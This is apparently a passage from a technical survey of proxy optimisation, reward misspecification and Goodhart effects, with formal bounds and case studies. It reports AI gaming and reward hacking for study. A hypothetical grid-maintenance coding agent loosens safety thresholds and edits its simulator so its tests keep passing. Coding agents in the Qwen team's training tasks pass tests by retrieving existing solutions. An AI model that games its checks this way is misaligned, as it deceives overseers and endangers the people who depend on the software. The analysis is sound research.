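The objection would not apply to an impossibility result about the optimum itself. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves such a result for proxies that omit something people care about. In its model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, called attributes, and the target increases with each of them. Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some up. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The proxy depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and increases with each one it includes.

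If optimisation settles on a state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, lowering one of them slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase an included attribute would raise the proxy, so the state would not have been optimal.

How much harm this does depends on how low the floor is. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, resources require $2^x+2^y\le 20$ and the proxy counts only happiness. With a floor of 0 for beauty, the optimised state was worth about 4.25. If the floor is $-100$ instead, the optimiser pushes beauty down to that level, happiness rises by only 0.07, and the total falls to about $-95.7$.

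Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact condition under which every incomplete proxy has this problem. For every level $u$, the set of states that meet the resource constraint and have a target value of at least $u$ must be compact when the floors are ignored, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Then, however low $u$ is, optimising the proxy eventually brings the target down to $u$ or below, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Their supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), shows that a form of diminishing returns is sufficient, in which the target value gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows (with some technical conditions on the target and the resource constraint).

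Neth gives an example where the condition fails. Resources limit $x+y$ to at most 5, the target is $x+2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Each unit shifted from $x$ to $y$ raises the target by 1, so maximising the proxy also maximises the target, wherever the floors are.

The model also assumes that included and omitted attributes compete for resources. Suppose happiness could never exceed beauty in the first example. Maximising happiness would then raise both to about 3.32, the best state for the target. This case is outside the model because more beauty makes more happiness possible. Before applying the theorem to a real proxy, we therefore need to know whether neglecting the omitted attributes raises the proxy's value.

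### When is maximising a proxy harmful?

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. It is too weak because it only shows that optimisation would do harm if the floors were low enough. Starting from two units each of happiness and beauty, with a floor of 0 for beauty, optimisation did a little good. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every target with a lower limit on how bad things can get. Passing the sum of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1 breaks compactness but leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the proxy fails in much the same way.

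He proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state that maximises the target has some omitted attribute above its floor. Optimising the proxy pushes every omitted attribute to its floor, so the result can't maximise the target, and regret is positive. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and the starting state is better than every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor. Optimising the proxy therefore leads to a worse state than the starting one.

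Actual Balance correctly distinguishes the two starting points in the example. It holds for three units of each good, which are worth more than any state without beauty, and fails for two units of each, which are worth less than the best state without beauty.

The condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it more or less states that the optimiser ends up in a worse state than it started in. But people can investigate it without knowing the whole target. Neth's example is a department that maximises its publication count. Publishing more papers of slightly lower significance may help, but if papers with no significance would leave research worse off than it is now, optimising the count without limit is harmful. This judgement requires only a ranking of states, whereas compactness also depends on how low the numbers can go.

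Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for decision theory. A utility function that includes everything people value is too complicated to write down, so any that people can write down is likely to omit something important. He applies the point to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, whose metrics he regards as proxies. The argument concerns the long run, so maximising such a metric may still do good for a while. Measuring what the proxy omits may also be worthwhile, as long as the burden of doing so is smaller than the regret from ignoring it.

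### Changes that restore a gain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the target can improve if the optimiser has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If it starts with two units of each good and must hold beauty at 2, it can raise happiness to 4, since $2^4+2^2=20$. The total rises from 4 to 6, because with beauty fixed, every gain on the proxy is also a gain on the target.

Another option is to let a person replace the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the system could destroy a great deal of beauty for a negligible gain in happiness before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system wastes no resources. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most target value per unit of resources, sufficiently small steps then improve the target. The two approaches can also be combined,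 so that at each step the system trades the least valuable attribute for the most valuable one and holds the others fixed. Under standard curvature assumptions, this process converges to the best state.

Neth replies that somebody would have to measure every attribute and its current importance, and that people use proxies because they can't do that. Holding an attribute fixed is also difficult if nobody can measure it. His more modest suggestion, to stop when things seem to be getting worse, limits optimisation but doesn't make the proxy safe to maximise.

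### How much information does a safe proxy need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about the target. In one hypothetical case, a coding agent maintains software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator to keep the tests passing.

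In the formal model, an outcome is a complete history of what happens. The designer assigns a proxy reward to every outcome before anyone knows which ones the agent can bring about. The agent then learns exactly how its policies lead to outcomes and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two baselines. The first is the contemporary value $V_0$, the best expected target value that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the target. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the primordial value $\bar V$, the best expected target value from competently maximising a reward unrelated to the target, which could mean rearranging the world into something unrecognisable.

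To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;D\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

bits of information about the target. Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which the agent can bring about any particular outcome it aims for, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the target value in the primordial case. $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, applied to two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown.

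The divergence is roughly the amount of information needed to point to a safe outcome. That outcome may be unattainable, so the designer also needs about $1/p$ fallbacks. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and $\bar\sigma$ drops out of the bound. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, the threshold is 0.5 and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the bound is about 4 bits times a million. A yes-or-no comparison conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least four million comparisons, which is expensive but not impossible.

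Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of fallbacks. The amount of information needed to point to a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. It reaches terabytes only if the safe fraction is around one in two to the power of several trillion. This could be true if almost every conceivable history is gibberish, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

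A more serious limitation is that the theorem treats the target values of different outcomes as independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the others. If the designer's preferences followed one of 1,000 known rules, ten bits would identify the rule and specify the target perfectly. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value. They argue that this barely reduces the number of fallbacks, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the clusters are still independent, whereas learned reward models depend on patterns that hold across many kinds of outcome. The result also covers only proxies that the designer fixes in advance, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that continuing to learn human preferences might avoid it.

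They also prove that a constrained agent can gain from a proxy with very little information. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all the best uninformed policies, then multiplies each policy's probability by $e^{\lambda f(\pi)}$ and rescales, where $f(\pi)$ is the policy's expected proxy reward and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. If those policies sometimes differ in target value, then for any limit in bits, however small, the agent can beat $V_0$ with some proxy within that limit and some positive $\lambda$. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the target plus independent noise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0, the target value initially increases at a rate proportional to the variance of target values among the starting policies, so a small amount of optimisation helps.

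For other proxies, the initial rate is the average covariance between proxy and target among the starting policies, and it can be negative. In the three-option example, the expected target value is 0.60 when the options start with equal probabilities. It falls to about 0.54 at $\lambda=6$, but is 0.80 at $\lambda=100$ and approaches 0.90 as $\lambda$ grows without limit. Mild optimisation mainly moves probability away from c, a decent option, and gives much of it to b. Only strong optimisation separates a from b, because their proxy scores are so close.

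## What is lost between the intention, the written specification and the reward?

Designers usually start with an intention, such as a robot that delivers parcels to the right door without hurting anyone. Somebody writes part of it down as a specification, and then a person or a program turns the specification into a reward that an optimiser can maximise. Each step can lose something. The second step is easier to study because a written specification is precise enough to prove theorems about, but even there the losses can be large.

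### Goals written in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for stating conditions on how a system behaves over time. Its formulas combine facts about the current state with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Eventually at the goal" is true of a run (a complete, endless history of what happens) if the agent reaches the goal at some point, however late. "Always outside the danger zone" is false if the agent enters the zone even once. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) combines two operators to express the task of swinging up a pendulum as "eventually always up", which permits any number of failed attempts as long as the pendulum finally stays upright.

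A single run either satisfies a formula or violates it. In a random environment one policy can produce many runs, so the natural target is the probability that a run satisfies the formula. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms instead maximise a discounted sum of rewards, so the designer has to find a reward that leads them to the right policy.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines two standards for translating a goal into a reward. The translation preserves optimal policies if every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the goal. It is robust if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ on the probability of success, there is a tolerance $\varepsilon'$ on the reward such that every policy within $\varepsilon'$ of the best reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best probability of success. The transition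 probabilities (the chances that an action leads from one state to another) are unknown during learning, so the same translation has to work whatever they are.

### Two routes to one goal

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal eventually. A safe route always gets there in 20 steps. A fast route gets there in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever. The obvious reward is 1 on arrival and 0 at all other times. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the safe route scores $\gamma^{20}$ and the fast route scores $0.9\gamma$.

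| Route | Probability of reaching the goal | Score at $\gamma=0.99$ | Score at $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | 0.818 | 0.980 |
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that maximises this reward perfectly takes the fast route and fails one time in ten. At 0.999 it takes the safe route. The optimal route changes where $\gamma^{19}=0.9$, which is near $\gamma=0.9945$. Discounting makes a late success worth less than an early one, although the two are equally good under the formula.

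Using a discount factor of 0.999 everywhere wouldn't solve the problem, because the fast route would still beat any safe route of 107 steps or more. A safe route of 5,000 steps would score about 0.007 and lose even to a shortcut that works 1% of the time. With a discount factor closer to 1, the same problem would still occur, but only for longer routes.

A map of the environment doesn't help either, because a route with few states can still be slow. Suppose the agent has to get through a single door, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001. It will eventually get through with probability 1, but at $\gamma=0.999$ this route scores only about 0.50. For any discount factor below 1, the fast route scores higher if the chance of getting through the door on each attempt is low enough.

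Alur and colleagues prove that a cleverer reward can't avoid this. They give a layout of just four states for which no discounted reward preserves optimal policies under all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Their proof compares two versions of the layout:

- In one version, action A leads to the goal for certain and action B leads to a waiting room with no way out. An acceptable reward must score A higher than B by some margin.
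- In the other version, A occasionally fails, and at each step the waiting room has a tiny chance of releasing the agent to the goal. B is now the better action because it reaches the goal with certainty.

If the release is slow enough, discounting makes it almost worthless. If A's failures are rare enough, they don't use up the margin. The reward then still scores A higher, which is now wrong.

### Average rewards

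One way to stop rewards from fading is to average them per step over the long run. If the agent receives 1 at every step once it has reached the goal, its expected average is the probability of reaching the goal, which is 1 for the safe route and 0.9 for the fast one. Alur and colleagues show that this translation preserves optimal policies for "eventually reach the goal", and that a similar one works for "never enter the region".

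Translating a specification into a reward can fail for goals that the agent must keep achieving. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to a charging station forever. One policy returns every 100 steps without fail. Another has a 90% chance of staying at the station permanently and a 10% chance of losing access to it for good. A reward of 1 for each step at the station gives the reliable policy an average of 0.01 per step and the risky one 0.90. Alur and colleagues prove that every finite-memory reward rule written without reference to a particular environment has a counterexample like this, because visits can always be rare enough to have almost no effect on the average.

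### When the learner doesn't know the environment

A tiny change in the transition probabilities can also reverse which policy is best, under average rewards as well as under the goals themselves. For example, a robot that must never get wet might have to choose between staying in room A and moving permanently to room B. One room floods with probability 0.0001 at each step, and the other never floods. Over an endless run the flood-prone room is certain to flood, so the robot succeeds with probability 1 in one room and 0 in the other. But if it explores for 1,000 steps, it has at least a 90% chance of seeing no flood, and then it can't tell the rooms apart.

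Alur and colleagues use a construction like this to show that no learning algorithm can give a "probably approximately correct" guarantee for safety goals. With such a guarantee, designers could calculate in advance, from the size of the environment and the accuracy they want, a limit on how often the algorithm proposes a bad policy, and that limit would hold with high probability.

Discounted rewards have algorithms with this guarantee. By the simulation lemma, for a fixed $\gamma$, a small error in the transition probabilities has only a small effect on the discounted return. This is why no robust translation from safety goals to discounted rewards exists. If near-optimal policies for the reward were always near-optimal for the goal, small errors in the transition probabilities would have little effect on the goal either, but in the example of the two rooms they have a large effect. The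 proof covers translations that add memory or extra states to the environment, if each step in the altered environment uses at most a fixed number of steps in the original.

Yang and colleagues, who worked on the problem at the same time, identified exactly which formulas are learnable. They are the ones that a fixed number of steps can settle, such as "stay dry for 100 steps". For every other formula, Yang and colleagues construct a pair of environments that a learner can tell apart only by seeing a transition of probability $p$. After $N$ samples, the chance that the learner hasn't seen it is at least $(1-p)^N$. The learner then has to guess, and in at least one of the two environments it guesses wrong at least half the time. Keeping the probability of failure below $q$ therefore requires $\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le q$, or

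$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2q)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $q=0.1$, this is about 1,600 samples if $p=0.001$ and about 161,000 if $p=0.00001$. No number chosen in advance is enough for every $p$. When Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on one of these pairs and lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

### What works when something is known

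These results rule out methods that must work in every environment, but a little knowledge of the environment can be enough to restore a guarantee. Yang and colleagues point to two algorithms from 2014. Brázdil and colleagues' algorithm requires the smallest transition probability in the environment, and Fu and Topcu's requires the time the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

Adding a deadline also makes a goal learnable, but it may change which policy is best. The safe route is still best with a deadline of 20 steps, but it always fails with a deadline of 10, where the fast route is best.

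For the reward of 1 on arrival, knowing how long a good policy takes gives an explicit bound. The discounted score can never exceed the probability of reaching the goal, because each success adds at most 1. If some policy is certain to arrive within $n$ steps, the best possible score is at least $\gamma^n$. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score therefore reaches the goal with probability at least $\gamma^n-\varepsilon$, so

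$$\text{regret}\le 1-\gamma^n+\varepsilon.$$

In the two-route example, the bound is about $0.02+\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.999$ and about $0.18+\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$, where the actual loss is 0.10. If the safe route took 1,000 steps, the designers would need a discount factor of about 0.99999 to keep the bound near 0.01, but reward errors at each step could then accumulate to as much as 100,000 times the size of a single error.

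Other constructions cover every temporal-logic goal, but they also depend on facts about the environment. Alur and colleagues describe one that turns "infinitely often" into "eventually". Each time the agent visits a required state, the altered environment ends the run in success with probability $1-\lambda$. A run that keeps returning is certain to end in success. If $\lambda=0.99$, a run that makes only ten visits has about a 10% chance of success. In every environment, the best policies for the altered task are also best for the original goal once $\lambda$ is close enough to 1. The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so in practice people pick a large default value and hope it is large enough.

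### A proof covers only what somebody wrote down

Even a reward that matches the specification perfectly would only get the optimiser to satisfy the specification, which may not say what its writer meant. One programming exercise asks for a function that sorts the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on in a list and leaves the others alone. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal specification for it with three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other positions are unchanged, and the chosen positions are in ascending order. The list [5, 1, 4, 2] should become [2, 1, 4, 5]. If the writer forgot the first condition, [0, 1, 4, 0] would also be acceptable, and someone could prove that a program that writes zeros to the chosen positions meets the specification.

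Yang, Li and their co-authors tested how well language models write such specifications. Experienced researchers first wrote reference specifications for all 164 exercises in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. Six language models then wrote their own from a description and a working program for each exercise. Comparing two specifications over all inputs is hard, so the test, COINS, starts with individual cases. A specification passes if a language model can prove that the specification accepts every correct input-output pair (about 756 per exercise) but fails to prove that it accepts any of ten incorrect pairs. The incorrect pairs come from deliberately broken copies of the program. The proof assistant Rocq checks every proof.

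The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced passing specifications for 46 exercises (28%), and the weakest model did so for two. But only 50 of the human-written references passed when Gemini supplied the proofs, so many of the failures probably come from weak proving.

For 29 exercises, both the reference specification and a model's specification passed every test. Yang and colleagues then tried to prove that the two were equivalent, meaning that each implies the other for all inputs. They succeeded in nine cases (31.0%). In three more, they proved one direction and judged by hand that the specifications were equivalent. In the other 17 they proved neither direction, which could mean that the specifications differ or that the prover wasn't good enough. They blame the prover and consider equivalence a poor measure of quality. The remaining 20 specifications (69%) therefore have no full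 formal proof of equivalence, though this doesn't show that they contain errors.

The check for overly loose specifications was weak. For all six models, every specification that passed the tests on correct pairs also passed those on incorrect pairs, so the second set of tests ruled out no further specifications. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the specifications were precise. However, the prover could decline to attempt a proof if it judged that a specification rejected a pair, and ten wrong answers per exercise are few compared with what an optimiser might try. The models also had a working program to copy from, whereas designers often have only an intention. Even a proof of equivalence would show only that two specifications match, and both could omit the same requirement.

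### Meeting a specification in an unintended way

The risk is greater when an AI agent writes the program and the proof together. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software projects with 2,705 formal specifications, written for the proof assistant Lean. In the main version of the task, the agent must write all the required functions and prove that they satisfy every specification. The strongest agent fully solved 27 projects. Agents sometimes replaced a reference algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is good engineering if the specifications include everything that matters. If the designers also cared about speed and no specification covered it, the proof would hold for a program they didn't want.

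One example in *Vero* is a bank ledger with the requirement that if an account doesn't exist, creating it gives it a balance of zero. If this were the only requirement, a program could easily satisfy it with a lookup function that reports every account as already existing, because the condition would never apply. Such tricks are harder when several specifications constrain the same function, as the benchmark's curators required for the projects they adapted from Python.

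Ye and colleagues also let agents submit formal proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference program is wrong. This audit found several errors that human reviewers had missed. It can't detect a specification that is merely too loose, because such a specification can be satisfied and the reference program may satisfy it.

### Rewards without a formal specification

Most rewards for coding agents come from tests, scoring rubrics or another model's judgement, not from a formal specification. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that a good reward signal needs three properties: it is scalable (cheap enough to produce for training), faithful (reflects most of what the user wants) and robust (hard to exploit as the model improves). It argues that most existing methods have only two. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture little of the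 user's intention. Language-model judges are scalable and more faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to scale.

Their own training tasks show how intentions get lost. The team builds tasks from software changes on GitHub, using the description of a change as the instruction and its tests as the reward. Some instructions refer to private Slack discussions that the agent can't see. Some tests require the agent to reproduce a typing error from the original code. The team built an AI judge to filter out bad tasks and compared it with human annotations. When it had examples and the original solution to refer to, it scored 91% on whether an instruction was clear but only 81% on whether the tests matched the instruction. (Both figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.)

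Tests also check only whether the final program passes, not how the agent produced it. Runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. After the team added the judge and began monitoring the agent's behaviour, the share of tasks solved by such hacking on three versions of a software benchmark fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

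The team conclude that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier. Their results support continued maintenance but don't show that every fixed reward must fail. The team call reward hacking inevitable under sustained optimisation and cite Skalse and colleagues, but that group's theorem allows a hackable proxy to have a good optimum. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide any non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. A developer who accepts only programs that come with a proof doesn't need such a procedure, but still faces the hard part of deciding what the proof should establish.

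### Many partial requirements instead of one objective

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing the single objective with a large family of partial proxies, each with its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. They aim to minimise the probability that a requirement drawn at random from the family is violated.

They use self-driving cars to explain why the thresholds matter. A common proxy is how well a model imitates human drivers on average. Suppose hazards make up one situation in 10,000. A model that adds 1 to its loss in every hazard but reduces its loss in routine driving by 0.001 has a lower average loss, although it is far more dangerous. With separate requirements, hazards have their own examples and threshold. Once routine driving meets its threshold, further improvement isn't rewarded and can't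 make up for a failure elsewhere.

Designers can also use the family to test a finished model on requirements it hasn't seen. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the designers want evidence that the model violates at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.05. They draw 600 new requirements at random, test the model on 139 new examples for each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold for every requirement. With 139 examples, the test detects a violation of that size at least half the time. If the model violated more than 1% of requirements by that much, each draw would have at least a 0.5% chance of revealing a violation, and the model's chance of passing all 600 tests would be at most $0.995^{600}$, or about 5%.

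The test requires 83,400 examples, regardless of the model's size. But the designers have to stop changing the model before the test. If they use the results to improve it or to choose between models, they need new data for the next test.

The guarantee also depends on the family of requirements. A requirement that nobody thought of cannot be drawn, and a catastrophic failure could lie within the permitted 1%. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model being trained.

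Their training method works in rounds, giving more weight to requirements that the model currently fails. They prove that the method satisfies all the training requirements with high probability, assuming a single model could satisfy them all with room to spare and each round of training comes close enough to the best result for its weights. They leave open when success on the training requirements extends to new ones. The method returns a random mixture of the models from all the rounds, which meets each requirement only on average. If the limit on collisions is 1%, a model that collides 2% of the time could make up half the mixture, as long as the other half never collides.

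## Why does accuracy on test data not carry over to the optimised solution?

Developers usually measure a reward model's error on responses from a fixed source, such as the language model before optimisation. Optimising against the reward model then makes high-scoring responses more common. Some of these score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them, so overrated responses turn up more often after optimisation than in the test. This change between the test data and the later responses is called a distribution shift.

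### One bad response in 10,000

Suppose a language model gives a worthless response, with a target value of 0, once in every 10,000 attempts. The reward model gives these responses the maximum score of 1. It scores all other responses correctly, and those scores are all below 1.

On ordinary responses the average error is 0.0001. The reward model would put about one in 5,000 random pairs of these responses in the wrong order, and a test on 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of containing no bad ones. But a policy that maximises the score produces only bad responses, so its average error is 1, 10,000 times the average on ordinary responses.

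KL divergence measures how far the policy has to move to get there. For a starting distribution $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big],$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Moving all the probability to the bad responses makes each of them 10,000 times as likely, which costs $\log(10{,}000)\approx 9.2$ nats. Smaller moves are much cheaper. Raising the share of bad responses to 1% costs only 0.036 nats, although it multiplies the average error by 100.

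An optimiser can also find the bad responses without changing the language model. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so here it returns a bad response whenever it draws one. The probability of drawing at least one is about 1% for $n=100$, 10% for $n=1{,}000$ and 63% for $n=10{,}000$.

### How much can the error grow?

Let $e(y)=P(y)-T(y)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates a response, and let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the factor by which optimisation changes its probability. The average error under the new policy is a reweighted average over the old distribution, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it:

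$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,e]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}=\text{RMS error}\times\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

The root-mean-square (RMS) error is the square root of the average squared error on the test distribution. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]-1$, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

In the one-in-10,000 example, the RMS error is $\sqrt{0.0001}=0.01$. The fully optimised policy has $w=10{,}000$ on the bad responses and $w=0$ elsewhere, so $1+\chi^2=10{,}000$. The bound is $0.01\times100=1$, which equals the actual error, so no better bound is possible from the RMS error and $\chi^2$ alone.

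Best-of-$n$ can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely, so $1+\chi^2\le n$ and the average error is at most $\sqrt n$ times the RMS error. With $n=100$ the bound is 0.1, ten times the actual error of 0.01.

A bound in terms of KL divergence needs an assumption about how rare large errors are. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ if, for every $\lambda$,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda(e-\bar e)}\big]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2},$$

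where $\bar e$ is the average error under $\pi_0$. Roughly speaking, large errors are then at least as rare as under a bell curve of width $\sigma$. Reweighting and Jensen's inequality give, for any $\lambda>0$,

$$\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\bar e\big)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda(e-\bar e)}\big]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing the best value, $\lambda=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, gives

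$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\bar e\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) credit Russo and Zou with a closely related bound. If $\sigma=0.1$ and the policy has moved 6.25 nats, the average error rises by at most $0.1\times\sqrt{12.5}\approx0.35$.

The scale $\sigma$ can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the one-in-10,000 example, the standard deviation is about 0.01, but the error rises by almost 1 over 9.2 nats, so $\sigma$ must be at least 0.23. Someone who used 0.01 for $\sigma$ would calculate that the error could rise by at most 0.04. An RMS error estimated from a small test set can also be badly wrong. In the 90% of cases where a test on 1,000 responses finds no bad ones, the estimate is zero.

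If the error can only vary within a range of width $M$, we don't have to estimate a scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that the average error can then change by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound is safe but often loose. With $M=1$, it guarantees a change of at most 0.1 only if the optimised policy stays within 0.02 nats of the starting policy.

Both bounds use the distance from the distribution on which developers measured the error. If they tested the reward model on responses from other language models, staying close to their own model doesn't guarantee that the test results still apply.

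### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. An error with a heavy tail has no finite $\sigma$, so the KL bound gives no limit.

A small KL divergence from the starting policy does not always limit the average proxy score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if proxy scores under the starting policy have a heavy tail and a finite average, then some policy has an average score as high as we like at a KL divergence as small as we like. They choose a high score $t$ and raise the probability of a response scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is any positive constant. These responses contribute at least $c$ to the average, since each scores above $t$. As $t$ grows, they become rarer and the KL divergence falls towards zero.

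The table shows this for $c=10$. The chance of exceeding $t$ is originally $t^{-3}$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case. Each policy raises the average score by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed case.

| $t$ | New share of scores above $t$ | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | $\chi^2$, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.67 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
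| 1,000 | 1% | 9.94 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.99 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

The KL divergence needed to reach the extra score stays near 10 nats if the error has a light tail, but falls almost to zero if the tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues show that if the target has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting policy can improve the target value only negligibly. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit while the target stays about where it was. The chi-squared bound still holds in this example because the RMS error is finite and $\chi^2$ rises steeply.

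These results don't require the error to be independent of the target. They apply to language models because each step adds one token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty will more likely increase both the score and the divergence, and may improve the target too. But they also describe an objective for which every near-optimal policy leaves the target almost unchanged. It passes the average score through a function that can approach 1 but never exceed it, then subtracts the KL divergence. With a heavy-tailed proxy, this objective can get arbitrarily close to 1. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that limit must have a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$, so its target value stays close to the starting value.

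If the error $X$ and the target $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's target value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies each probability by $e^{(X+V)/\beta}$, which is the product of $e^{X/\beta}$ and $e^{V/\beta}$. The result requires independence, under which optimising the sum raises the target just as much as optimising the target alone.

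It isn't enough for the proxy to be right on average at every level of the target. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the target follows a standard bell curve. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the target lies between $-1$ and $1$, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the error. If we keep only responses above a rising cut-off, their average target value approaches 1 and goes no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a high cut-off favours the top of the range from $-1$ to $1$.)

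### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous.

Sampling can miss extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. They warn that they searched only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

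Later work by Zhang and colleagues found similar results. They report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like their training data, so they created heavy tails artificially to study them. They also ran adversarial attacks on reward models. In both settings they compared KL with higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalise large probability ratios more heavily (order 2 equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$). The Rényi penalty kept the proxy more closely aligned with the reward that stood in for the target than KL did.

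They also prove that best-of-$n$ avoids the worst of the heavy-tail problem. If the chance of a score exceeding $t$ falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$, the average score grows at most like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. The last policy in the table makes the highest scores a billion times as likely, and best-of-$n$ would need at least a billion samples to do the same.

Scores are bounded in practice, so strictly speaking their tails can't be heavy. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead measures how densely each prompt's responses cluster near the maximum score. Bounded scores don't make a proxy safe by themselves. In the one-in-10,000 example, the error never exceeds 1, but full optimisation still produces only worthless responses.

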